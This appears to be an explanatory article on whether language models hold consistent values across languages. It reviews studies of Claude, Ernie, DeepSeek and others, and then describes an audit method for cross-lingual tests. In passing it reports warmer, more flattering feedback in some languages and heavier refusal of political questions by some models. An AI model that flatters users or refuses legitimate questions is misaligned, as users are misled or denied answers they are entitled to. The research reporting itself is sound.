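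Asking the same questions in each language would solve this problem. *An ILR-Informed Evaluation of Claude Across Six Languages* (Baluta, 2026) tested Sonnet 4.6 this way, using a framework based on the scale US government agencies use to rate language skills. But it tested only English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German, so it does not cover the contrast between Hindi and Russian.

### Claude as its own judge

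Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own conversations and those of two closely related models. If it fails to detect flattery when writing in Arabic, it may also fail to detect it when labelling Arabic conversations.

The labels are also English words, so the problem of near-equivalents applies here too. Hindi has a polite word for "you", "aap", which speakers routinely use with strangers. A labeller using English ideas of politeness might count it as respect or warmth, although a Hindi speaker would notice it only if it were missing. Some of the warmth recorded in Hindi could therefore come from the grammar.

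The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked for bias in the labeller by translating 800 conversations into eight languages and labelling the translations. Since only the language differed, any change in the labels would come from the labeller. But a translated English answer may keep its English manner, so the labeller might treat translations consistently and still misread the forms of politeness Claude uses when it writes in Hindi from the start. Anthropic could not rule out some remaining bias.

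Anthropic also points out that the models' profiles match their reputations, with Sonnet 4.6 seen as warm and Opus 4.7 as prone to hedging. This supports the method a little, since users had made similar comments. But part of the reputation comes from Anthropic's own descriptions, as The Decoder notes. The match also concerns differences between models, not between languages.

Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on their own because the conversations are private. In a separate pilot, Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations without seeing the raw data, which stayed on its servers. They were free to publish findings inconvenient for the company. A similar arrangement would let native speakers of Hindi or Arabic design their own labels, and let researchers use another company's model to apply labels.

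### Causes and intentions

Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suspects they arise because the amount and kind of training data vary by language, but it has not traced any difference to particular data or to a stage of training. It also has not measured how the differences affect users, for example whether people who get warmer feedback make worse decisions.

It is also unclear how much of the variation is desirable. Some of it may follow the conversational norms of each language, and hilaryan argues that imposing English rigor on every language would itself be a bias. But hilaryan also warns that text scraped from the web does not always show accurately how a community talks, so warmth in Hindi may reflect the available text more than Hindi speakers' preferences. Anthropic says that deciding how Claude's values should vary would require understanding and weighing the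 views of the people who speak each language.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's final authority on Claude's character, does not specify how Claude's values should vary between languages. Its general rule is that Claude may adapt its tone but should keep its values constant. This rule is hard to apply to warmth, which the constitution lists among Claude's core values, along with caution and honesty, but which is also a large part of what people mean by tone. The rule is easier to apply to the contents of an answer. For example, Claude could praise the café more in Hindi than in Russian, as long as it tells both owners that the plan fails if only a quarter of their customers come back.

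## What causes the differences: question, reasoning and training data

When a model judges the paternity ultimatum differently in English and Chinese, both the input language and the reasoning language have usually changed. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by also testing mixed conditions, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning.

### Separating the question from the reasoning

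The researchers used 847 stories from an English-language forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took another 1,048 from a Chinese collection and rewrote them in the same first-person style. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Ernie 4.5 from the Chinese company Baidu, then judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. To set the reasoning language, the researchers told each model in the prompt that it was a native speaker of English or Chinese who thought only in that language.

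Let Y(input, reasoning) be the percentage of stories in which a model condemns the narrator, with EN for English and CN for Chinese. The two effects are:

input effect = ½ × ( |Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)| )

reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

Each formula changes one language while the other stays fixed, and averages the size of the two resulting changes. Ernie condemned these shares of the narrators in the forum stories:

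| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the story's language moved Ernie's rate by 2.5 points when the model reasoned in English and 2.8 when it reasoned in Chinese, an average input effect of 2.65 points. Changing the reasoning language moved the rate by 21.2 points for English stories and 26.5 for Chinese ones, an average reasoning effect of 23.85 points.

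Ernie is an extreme case. Averaged over the nine models, the reasoning effect was 7.2 points on the forum stories and the input effect was 3.5. The effects were almost the same on the Chinese-origin stories, at 6.9 and 3.3 points. Reasoning in Chinese generally made models more lenient, and they were already lenient in English. The forum's users condemned 54 percent of the narrators, while the models condemned about 40 percent on average.

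Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the forum stories with eight of the models, using Google Translate for the Chinese versions. The averages were again about 3 and 8 points, so the choice of translator doesn't explain the result. But three models account for the whole difference:

| | Input effect | Reasoning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie | 6.7 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| Nemotron | 0.8 | 7.7 |
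| Average of the other five | 3.3 | 3.3 |

For the other five models, including Claude and Qwen, the language of the reasoning mattered no more than the language of the story. The repeat is also a better guide to individual models than the original table of rates, which contains some figures that can't be right. For example, the table shows Grok's condemnation rate rising by 19 points when it reasoned in Chinese about English stories, although only 12 percent of its verdicts flipped.

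Models also did not always reason in the language they were told to use. When Ernie was told to reason in English about stories in Chinese, it did so for 37 percent of the forum stories and none of the Chinese-origin ones. Even so, it condemned 43.6 percent of the narrators in the Chinese-origin stories when told to reason in English, and 31.5 percent when told to reason in Chinese. If it reasoned in Chinese both times, something else in the instruction changed its verdicts, perhaps the request to be a native English speaker. Among the six models that complied more than 90 percent of the time, the effect of the reasoning language was 5.2 points and that of the input language was 3.5.

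In a small follow-up to test whether models were playing the part of a Chinese person, three models were instructed to answer in Chinese but apply exactly the principles they would use in English. Ernie's Chinese verdicts had differed from its English ones on half of the 30 stories, and with the new instruction they differed on 37 percent. Qwen and Claude each had only one fewer differing verdict, which is too small a change to draw conclusions from.

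### Why counting flips gives a different answer

The researchers also counted how many individual verdicts flipped, and divided the flip rate for a change of reasoning language by the flip rate for a change of input language. This ratio should be around 2 if reasoning mattered twice as much, but it ranged from 0.56 to 1.15. On the Chinese-origin stories, changing the language of the story flipped 17.1 percent of Claude's verdicts, while changing the language Claude reasoned in flipped 10.1 percent.

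Counting flipped verdicts and comparing condemnation rates give different results because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. Changing the story's language flipped 28 percent of Ernie's verdicts on the forum stories but raised its condemnation rate by only 2.5 points, so about 15 of every 100 verdicts must have flipped towards condemnation and 13 away from it. Changing the reasoning language flipped 32 percent and lowered the rate by 21 points, so about 27 of every 100 verdicts became lenient and only 5 became harsh.

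Across all the models, Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of answers that differed only in the reasoning language. The verdict flipped in 19.3 percent of the pairs, and 68 percent of those flips went from condemning the narrator to excusing them. The net change is 19.3 × (0.68 − 0.32), or about 7 percentage points toward excusing the narrator, which matches the average reasoning effect.

The reasoning language therefore has a larger effect on how severe a model is, but the input language changes at least as many verdicts in most of the models. Those input flips are hard to interpret because retelling a story within one language also flips many verdicts, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in English. Li and colleagues asked each question once per condition, with the models set to always choose the most likely next word. This setting removes most of the randomness between repeated answers,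 but not the sensitivity to wording. The study has no paraphrase baseline, so we can't tell how many of the input flips are due to Chinese.

Noise is a poor explanation for the shift towards leniency, though. If every verdict were equally likely to flip, a model that condemned fewer than half of the narrators would become harsher, because most of its verdicts were lenient to begin with.

### Harsher judgments or different priorities

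A model that excuses more people in Chinese may simply be more lenient, or it may care about different things. To find out which, Li and colleagues had five language models rate how far each narrator was guided by care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The ratings ran from −2 (the narrator acted against the principle) to +2 (it was the narrator's main principle), and the researchers used the median. They also split authority into family and social authority, which made seven concerns. They then fitted this equation to each model's verdicts in each condition:

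log( P / (1 − P) ) = β₀ + β₁ × care + β₂ × loyalty + … + β₇ × purity

P is the probability that the model condemns the narrator. β₀ is the model's baseline severity, and each of the other numbers measures how much one concern changes the verdict. A severity shift is a change in β₀, and a priority shift is a change in the order of the other numbers.

Ernie's change is almost entirely a severity shift. When it reasoned about English stories in Chinese instead of English, its β₀ fell from 0.22 to −0.73. For a story that scores zero on every concern, this lowers the probability of condemnation from 55 to 33 percent. Its coefficient for care barely moved, from −0.76 to −0.75, so it was still more forgiving towards narrators who acted out of care, by about the same amount.

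The models ranked priorities in a similar order across conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. The lowest correlation was above 0.82. Li and colleagues conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese, and that developers could correct this leniency more easily than they could correct a change in what a model values.

A correlation of 0.88 in a list of seven is about what results when three pairs of neighbours trade places. That could easily happen by chance here, because care had by far the largest influence in every model and several of the other numbers were close to zero. The number for purity changed more systematically. It was lower in all nine models when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, by between 0.05 and 0.26 on the forum stories, which means the models were a little more forgiving of narrators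 guided by purity. But all nine results depend on the same ratings, and the raters agreed less about purity than about any other concern, so a single flaw in the ratings might have produced all of them.

The paper's conclusion also makes a stronger claim, that the reasoning language "activates genuinely different moral frameworks on identical facts". The evidence is three stories, including the one about the couple in the shower. In another, a woman learns from her husband's background check that her brother has a secret daughter, and she tells their parents. A model condemned her for violating her brother's privacy when everything was in English, but excused her when everything was in Chinese because she had acted out of concern for "family truth and responsibility". In the third, the administrator of a discussion site deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. The English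 answer called this censorship, while the Chinese answer excused it, partly on the grounds that social media management in China emphasizes "a clean cyberspace", though nothing in the story places the site in China.

These explanations appeal to different principles, but they are weak evidence for a general change of framework. The researchers picked the stories because the verdict had flipped and the moral ratings had changed a lot. They also compared all-English with all-Chinese conditions, so the cases can't show that the reasoning language was responsible. A shift in severity would also produce different explanations, because excusing someone requires a different justification from condemning them.

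However, the regression can also miss some changes in a model's priorities. In the story of the secret daughter, one answer is about what the woman owes her brother and the other is about what she owes her family. Both concern loyalty, so a model could switch from one answer to the other while its number for loyalty stayed the same. The severity shift describes the average over hundreds of stories well, but priorities could still change in particular stories in ways too specific for a list of seven concerns to detect.

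### Other differences between English and Chinese reasoning

Li and colleagues found that Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as English reasoning. Much of this difference may be due to the script, since a Chinese translation of an English text normally needs only about a third as many characters. Shorter explanations also tended to accompany lenient verdicts, and a model that deliberates less may find fewer faults in a narrator. Comparing Chinese and English reasoning with similar amounts of content would show whether length affects the verdicts.

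It is also unclear how much the content of the reasoning contributes to the differences. Among the quarter of pairs whose written reasoning was most similar in the two languages, 14.5 percent of verdicts still flipped, compared with 19.3 percent overall. The rate fell to 2.9 percent when the final explanations were very similar too, but this is expected, because explanations of opposite verdicts are bound to differ.

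The study's biggest limitation is that it covers only English and Chinese. Reasoning in Arabic or Hindi might make models just as lenient, in which case the cause would be the switch away from English rather than anything specific to Chinese. Li and colleagues compare their result with the foreign-language effect in people. Ernie fits this comparison badly because it became far more lenient in Chinese, which should be one of the least foreign languages to a model made by a Chinese company.

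### Tracing answers to training text

If models judge differently in different languages, the text they learned from may be the cause. Few developers publish that text, but the makers of OLMo 2 do. The tool OLMoTrace searches it for word sequences that also appear in the model's answers. Farid and colleagues used the tool on more than 26,000 of the model's English answers to moral dilemmas, about 6,000 Chinese answers, and 194 answers in each of five languages to the dilemmas that needed no translation.

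About 3.1 percent of the English text matched the training text word for word, and the overlap was similarly low in the other languages. The overlap was almost the same for correct and incorrect verdicts. Farid and colleagues infer that the model generalizes from many sources instead of repeating memorized judgments. Their method can rule out extensive copying, but it would not detect a judgment that the model had memorized and rephrased.

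The matching documents came from different parts of the training data depending on the language of the answer. More than 90 percent of those for English answers came from the main web crawl, compared with 72 to 78 percent for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51 percent for Chinese and 18 percent for Russian. Many of the Chinese matches came from StarCoder, a collection of computer code, and more of the Russian matches came from later stages of training. About 97 percent of the web pages that matched English answers were in English, and 89 percent of those that matched Chinese answers were in Chinese. This is almost inevitable, because a Chinese phrase can match word for word only in Chinese text.

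A match does not show that a document caused an answer. Suppose the model writes that "it is important to consider the feelings of everyone involved", and OLMoTrace finds those words on a page of wedding advice. Thousands of other pages contain similar sentences, so the model would probably have written the same thing without that page. An essay about filial duty could also influence the model's verdicts without sharing any phrases with its answers. Computer code is an unlikely source of moral views, and the matches with it may come from ordinary Chinese phrases in comments and documentation.

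Farid and colleagues accept that the matches are not evidence of cause. To find a cause, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the answers change.

### State media and answers about China

Waight, Yang and colleagues did this for political opinions in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026). They first looked for text from Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text used for training. About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the collection, shared substantial wording with that media. That is roughly 41 times as many as matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, only about 12 percent of the matching documents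 came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove the material simply by blocking those sites.

To test for causation, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on state-coordinated news. They asked the original and altered models the same questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After as few as 6,400 additional documents, the altered model gave the more pro-government answer of the two nearly 80 percent of the time. Any extra Chinese text might have had an effect, so they also trained versions on other Chinese media and on general Chinese web text. UC San Diego reports that the scripted state news made answers more favourable than either did.

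The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable to the government, not by how much. An answer that only leaves out one criticism counts the same as one that praises the government. The altered model was also small and old, and it was trained on the state news last, which may have given that text more influence than if it had been mixed into a full training run.

Nobody outside the companies can repeat this test on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the models' answers. In *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, they put 828 questions, such as whether a particular leader is a good one, to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet in Chinese and English. Bilingual people then judged which answer was more favourable to the country in question. They chose the Chinese-language answer 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8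 percent of the time, which is close to chance, for questions about other countries.

The difference comes from which texts were common in the training data, and governments can influence that. The comparison with other countries makes conceptual variation an unlikely explanation. If the Chinese word for "good" set a lower standard than the English one, every country's leaders should have looked better in Chinese. The difference is also not a considered value, since nothing suggests that the models, or the companies that trained them, weighed the arguments and decided that China's government deserves more praise from Chinese speakers.

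A wider comparison of 37 countries, each with a language spoken mainly in that country, found a similar pattern. In countries with less press freedom, models described national institutions more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers have since reproduced the main results with current ones.

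Developers' decisions can affect a model's answers more than the language of the question does. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models 145 political questions. Models made in China refused far more often than others and gave shorter and less accurate answers. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign developers. The gap between developers narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

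Both influences could affect answers to moral dilemmas. The story of the administrator who deletes controversial threads is about censorship, and the Chinese answer's phrase about a clean cyberspace sounds more like official language than ordinary moral reasoning. State news is much less likely to have covered a dispute about showering.

### Whether languages share concepts inside the model

Extra training on state news in Chinese also changed a model's answers in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese. The effect could have been limited to Chinese only if the model stored its opinions separately for each language. Its spread fits Anthropic's evidence that Claude shares concepts between languages.

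*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and other languages, and found that they formed shared representations even when no language dominated. This suggests that the sharing doesn't depend on a model translating everything into English concepts. Altering a small set of features in a model's final layers could also change the language of its output, so much of the choice of language seems to happen late in the model's processing.

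How much a model shares concepts across languages still depends on its training data. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how far the same internal concepts became active for matching English and Mandarin sentences. It subtracted the overlap between randomly paired sentences to exclude concepts that are active for almost any text. The remaining overlap was near zero for GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, and higher for the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. The two studies are compatible, because a model doesn't need a dominant language to form shared concepts but does need enough text in both languages.

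Neither study examined concepts like duty or fairness. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer by looking for values inside four models. It used twelve values that the Chinese government promotes, including harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. DeepSeek wrote dilemmas based on reports in the newspaper People's Daily, each with one option that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it, usually for personal or short-term gain. After filtering, the 14,400 dilemmas were translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, and students checked the translations.

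While a model reads an option, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. Xu and colleagues averaged these states over the options that uphold a value and subtracted the average for the options that sacrifice it. The result is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding a multiple of it to the model's state as it answers pushes the model towards the value:

new state = old state + α × direction

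α sets the strength of the push. Directions calculated from Chinese text also raised support for the values in the other five languages, so whatever the directions represent is at least partly shared across languages.

Because the rejected options are often selfish, the directions may represent decent behaviour in general, or the answer most people would approve of, rather than patriotism or harmony in particular. A better test would check whether, in every language, the direction for patriotism changes answers about patriotism more than answers about honesty.

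Even with shared directions, the models' ordinary answers varied between languages. Before any intervention, a small Mistral model's support for the twelve values scored 63.6 in Chinese, 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. Qwen models, which have trained on more Chinese, were more consistent, so Mistral's low Chinese score may partly reflect weak comprehension. The result also shows that a model can use a shared representation of a value in two languages but support that value more in one than in the other, much as Ernie can keep the same priorities with a different baseline.

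### Whether training values in one language changes the others

A model can give the same answers in two languages without transferring opinions between them, for instance because its training texts in both languages contain similar opinions. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) therefore changed a model's opinions in English and checked whether its opinions in other languages changed too.

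One study asked 15 models, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, whether they agreed with 239 political statements from websites that help voters choose a party. Nine models changed their answers too much when the wording changed, so the study excluded them. The remaining six gave similar answers in all five languages, with a few exceptions. For example, support for environmental protection was higher in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Answers differed much more between models than between languages.

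Weeber and colleagues then trained two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos. For each statement, they rewarded either agreement or disagreement, depending on whether they wanted the model to become more left-wing or more right-wing. The models' opinions moved in the intended direction in all five languages, by almost the same amount. If the models had a separate set of opinions for each language, only their English answers should have moved.

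This supports the idea that models answer uniformly on subjects such as educating daughters because a firm position trained in English carries over to other languages, at least widely used European ones.

Values can also carry over between languages unintentionally. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) measured how English-only fine-tuning affected the compassion in a model's answers. Training on general instructions lowered the model's score by 23.8 percentage points in English and 15.7 in other languages. Training on programming tasks raised it by 8.3 points in English and 9.9 in other languages. Incomplete transfer, as with the general instructions, could create a difference between languages, because a model that began equally compassionate in all of them would end up about 8 points lower in English. But the test had only 30 English questions, so the gap between 23.8 and 15.7 may be due to chance.

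Much less is known about languages with little training text. Weeber and colleagues expect a model to behave in such a language much as it does in English, because it has learned little else to follow. But *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) cites earlier research in which values transferred unevenly between languages with a lot of data and those with little. Repeating the manifesto training and asking the questions in Hindi, Swahili and Amharic would test the two expectations against each other, provided the models understood the statements well enough to have an opinion about them.

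## How to test a model and interpret the result

A model that gives different verdicts in two languages may have inconsistent values, but there are more ordinary causes to check first. A tester can take them in this order:

| Step | What it checks |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeat and reword each question within each language | Noise |
| 2. Have bilingual speakers check the translations, and add items written natively in each language | Poor translation |
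| 3. Test whether the model understands each item | Weak command of the language |
| 4. Replace the disputed word with a plain description, then with rival near-equivalents | Conceptual variation |
| 5. Put the same items to native speakers | Whether the difference follows local usage |
| 6. Speak of value inconsistency only if a clear difference remains | |

The order matters because the later steps rely on the earlier ones. For example, if a model has misread a story, replacing the word "fair" may change its verdict for reasons unrelated to fairness. None of the studies described so far included all six steps.

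### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a model says yes to a question with probability p in English and q in Polish, and we take one answer in each language. The two answers differ if one is yes and the other is no:

disagreement between languages = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two separate English answers differ from each other with probability 2p(1 − p), and two Polish answers with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is the disagreement we should expect from noise alone:

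average disagreement within languages = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, answers differ 42 percent of the time between the languages. They differ 18 percent of the time within the first language and 48 percent within the second, which averages 33 percent. The excess is 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09, which is (0.9 − 0.6)².

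The excess is zero when the model has the same stance in both languages, however unstable its answers are. For a set of questions, it is the average of (p − q)². Squaring shrinks small gaps, so a gap of 10 percentage points gives an excess of only 0.01. It also removes the direction of the gap, so a tester should also report the average of p − q, which shows whether the model is generally more lenient in one language.

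The correction works only if comparisons within a language include the same kinds of noise as comparisons between languages. A translation is a new wording, so the answers compared within English should also come from different wordings. A tester who repeats the same English sentence will underestimate the noise and attribute an effect of wording to Polish.

The baseline also has to come from the same model and the same questions. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated their dilemmas, DeepSeek V3's verdicts changed more than three times as often as GPT-4.1's. The kind of case mattered even more. After small edits to a story, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for verdicts that blamed only the other person.

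### Changes of format

Changing the instructions can also change the verdict, even when the story stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and 22.5 percent of verdicts flipped. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8 percent flipped. When they gave the models only the story, without asking for a judgment, the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38 to 9 percent.

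The labels on the answer options can also change a model's choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated an earlier study of self-driving car dilemmas and found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed the models' choices. Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Every model showed at least one bias caused by the form of the answer, whatever its reasoning setting.

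One such bias is a preference for the word "yes" or the word "no". To detect it, Huang asked models whether they approved of an act and, separately, whether they opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the act when this requires answering "yes", and p₋ the probability when it requires answering "no":

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

These invented figures show how the bias could look like a difference in values:

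| | Yes to "Do you approve?" | No to "Do you oppose?" | Stance | Pull towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hindi | 60% | 60% | 0.2 | 0 |

The model has the same stance in both languages, but a tester who asked only whether it approved would find a 20-point gap between them. Real biases can be larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had a bias of 0.70 towards "no", where 1 is the maximum.

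Reversing the question can miss a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on that test, but it tended to give an affirmative verdict even when the answers were neutral labels such as A and B. This tendency reached 0.42 on the same scale.

Researchers can instead let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify the answer. Huang found that two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers. The classified stances also correlated at 0.87 with the models' ratings of the same acts on numerical scales. A multilingual test would need to check the classifiers separately in each language.

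A model can have a stance even if its answers change with the format of the question. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that people's moral judgments also shift with the order and wording of questions. It describes presenting the options in both orders as standard practice. A tester should do this in every language and average the two results within each language.

### Checking translations and comprehension

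A test can be flawed even if professionals translated it. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) audited part of MMMLU, a professionally translated multiple-choice knowledge test. They found major defects in 38 of 144 sampled items, including 23 whose answer options no longer matched the originals. Because a moral test has no answer key, researchers could mistake such errors for a change in the model's values.

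National AI institutes and government offices met similar problems when they jointly tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Participants from places including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Union translated more than 6,000 prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The lessons about method still apply, although the models are now old and the tests, which ran until February 2025, concerned harmful requests rather than moral dilemmas.

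Their main lesson about translation is that translating a prompt literally may change what it tests. One prompt in the Cantonese test depended on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* being under copyright. The reviewers judged the answers by Canadian law, under which that copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful. Errors can also accumulate when a prompt is translated more than once. Some prompts were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so any mistake in the English carried over to the Telugu.

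The exercise's rules required translators to leave names such as Jane Smith unchanged, but its conclusions say that names and places may need adapting. Either choice can distort a test of values. A Telugu story about Jane Smith reads oddly, while a Telugu name may suggest that the events happen in India. Stating the country in every version solves most of the problem, and the tester can also try both kinds of name in some of the stories.

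Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, set useful standards for translating prompts. A translation should preserve the meaning rather than the individual words, sound like something a native speaker would ask, and keep the same level of formality. In a moral story, the characters should also seem as blameworthy as they do in the original. Bilingual readers could rate how sympathetic each character seems in each version. This would reveal phrases such as the Chinese "lies flat", which can change how readers judge a character even if the events are all translated correctly.

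Stories first written in the second language and then translated into English provide a further check. If a model is more lenient in Polish on stories translated from English, but more lenient in English on stories translated from Polish, the cause is probably something about translated text. A real difference between the languages should make the model more lenient in the same language on both sets.

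To test comprehension, the tester can ask factual questions about each story, such as who did most of the work, in the story's own language. These questions belong in a separate conversation so that they don't influence the verdict. Without this check, a misunderstanding can look like good judgment. In the joint exercise, one French prompt contained an instruction to avoid topics such as space travel, followed by a coded question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded the question as one about the largest country in the world, and its answer counted as acceptable.

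The tester also has to record which language the model used. Only 61 percent of the answers that Yeom and colleagues sampled were in the requested language. In the joint exercise, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, so its Cantonese results may partly reflect its behaviour in English. The tester also needs to record the language of the written reasoning, because it can shift verdicts separately from the language of the question.

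### Changing the disputed word

If a difference survives these checks, the next step is to ban the disputed word, as in Chalmers's test, and ask in plain terms about Ewa and Marek's agreement and pay. The model still gets the original question for comparison.

A smaller gap after this change suggests that the word was responsible, but the description may also have made the question easier. Comparing near-equivalent words helps to separate these explanations. In Polish, the tester could use "sprawiedliwy" (just), "uczciwy" (honest or fair) and the borrowed word "fair". If the verdicts vary as much among these three words as between Polish and English, vocabulary could account for the original gap. If all three words produce the same verdicts and these still differ from the English ones, vocabulary is a much less likely cause.

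Some moral disagreements cannot be described in plainer terms. In those cases, the tester can ask about a decision, such as whether Marek should give Ewa another 300 euros. If the model's answer is clearly yes in English and no in Polish, the meaning of "fair" cannot explain the difference.

### Comparing the model with native speakers

Native speakers should answer both the original questions and the plain descriptions, each in their own language. Three results are especially informative:

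- English and Polish speakers differ over "fair" and "sprawiedliwy" but agree on the descriptions. If the model does the same, it is following local usage.
- Speakers of the two languages agree on both kinds of question, but the model's answers differ. The cause is then more likely to be the model's training than the meaning of the words.
- Speakers differ even on the descriptions. They may have different opinions, which the model could have learned from them. It would still be inconsistent, because one system would be giving both answers to the same question.

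An expert's impression can't replace this comparison. When Baluta gave Claude an ambiguous sentence, Claude declined to choose a meaning in all three German runs but chose one in Spanish without mentioning the ambiguity. Baluta, who assessed all the answers alone, attributes this to a German preference for explicit clarification. That may be right, but only answers from German and Spanish speakers could show whether the speakers differ in the same way.

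With a hundred speakers per language, the margin of error on each question is up to about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect large differences such as the one over knowing how to ski. If a language has several centres, the speakers should come from more than one of them, since speakers in Hong Kong and Beijing differed over "bu daode".

### A worked audit

Suppose a tester has 200 stories in English and Polish that have passed the checks on translation and comprehension. Each ends by asking whether an outcome was fair, with "sprawiedliwy" in the Polish version. All the figures in this audit are invented:

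| | Verdicts that differ between languages | Expected from noise | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 34 | 18 | 16 (0.08) |
| Disputed word replaced | 24 | 18 | 6 (0.03) |

A tester who counted only differing verdicts would report that the model's values changed in 17 percent of cases. More than half of those differences are noise, because the model would give different verdicts on about 18 stories even if the test were repeated in the same language.

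The excess of 0.08 could mean that the model's stance reverses completely in 16 stories and stays the same in the others. It could also mean a gap of about 28 percentage points in every story, since 0.28 squared is about 0.08. To tell these apart, the tester has to repeat each story many times and look at the stories individually.

Replacing the disputed word removes 10 of the 16 excess differences, so the simplest interpretation is that most of the gap was conceptual variation. The other 6 may be value inconsistency. The table does not show which of the 24 stories account for them, because real and random differences look the same when each story has only one answer per language.

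The sample is also small. If the tester made only one comparison of each kind per story, the excess of 16 has a margin of error of about 12, so the true figure could be from 4 to 28, and there is probably some real difference between the languages. The excess of 6 has a margin of about 11, so there may be no value inconsistency, or as much as the original excess of 16. The drop from 16 to 6 could also be due to chance.

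Asking each question twenty times in each language would remove most of this uncertainty for these 200 stories, but it would not show whether they are typical of other stories. If the model fully reversed its stance in 16 of the 200, the margin of error for similar stories would still be about 8 in 200. Using four times as many stories would halve that proportion.

Suppose the tester does this and finds a story for which 95 percent of the model's English answers are that Marek should pay Ewa more, but only 10 percent of its Polish answers are. Suppose also that the result holds across wordings, the model answers factual questions about the story correctly, and English and Polish speakers agree about the case. That would be good evidence of value inconsistency, at least for that kind of case.

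### Measurement invariance

Comparing questionnaire scores requires an additional assumption. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if respondents with the same attitude are equally likely to give each answer, whatever group or language they belong to. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, states the definition formally:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

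X is the answer, ξ is the attitude, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. For a given attitude, the distribution of answers should be the same in every group.

Take the invented item "It matters to me that people are treated fairly", which respondents rate from 1 to 5. A simple model of the answers is:

answer = intercept + loading × concern for fairness + noise

The loading says how much the answer rises when the concern rises by one point. The intercept is the answer a respondent with no concern for fairness would give on average. Researchers distinguish levels of invariance by how much of this equation is the same in both languages:

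| Level | What is the same in both languages | What we can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The item groups with the same other items | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | Also the loading | How the concern relates to other attitudes |
| Scalar | Also the intercept | Average scores |
| Strict | Also the amount of noise | The spread of scores as well |

The Polish item would fail at the first level if answers to it correlated with people's views on courts and laws, while answers to the English item correlated with their views on sharing. It would fail at the second if nearly everyone agreed with the Polish wording, so that people who cared strongly about fairness scored barely higher than others. It would fail at the third if the Polish wording sounded more demanding, so that everyone chose a slightly lower number.

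The third failure alone makes a comparison of averages misleading. Suppose the loading is 1 in both languages, and the intercept is 1 in English and 0.5 in Polish. A respondent whose concern for fairness is 3 scores 4 in English and 3.5 in Polish. A tester would wrongly conclude that the respondent cares less about fairness in Polish. A real difference can also disappear, since a concern of 3 in English and 3.5 in Polish would both give a score of 4.

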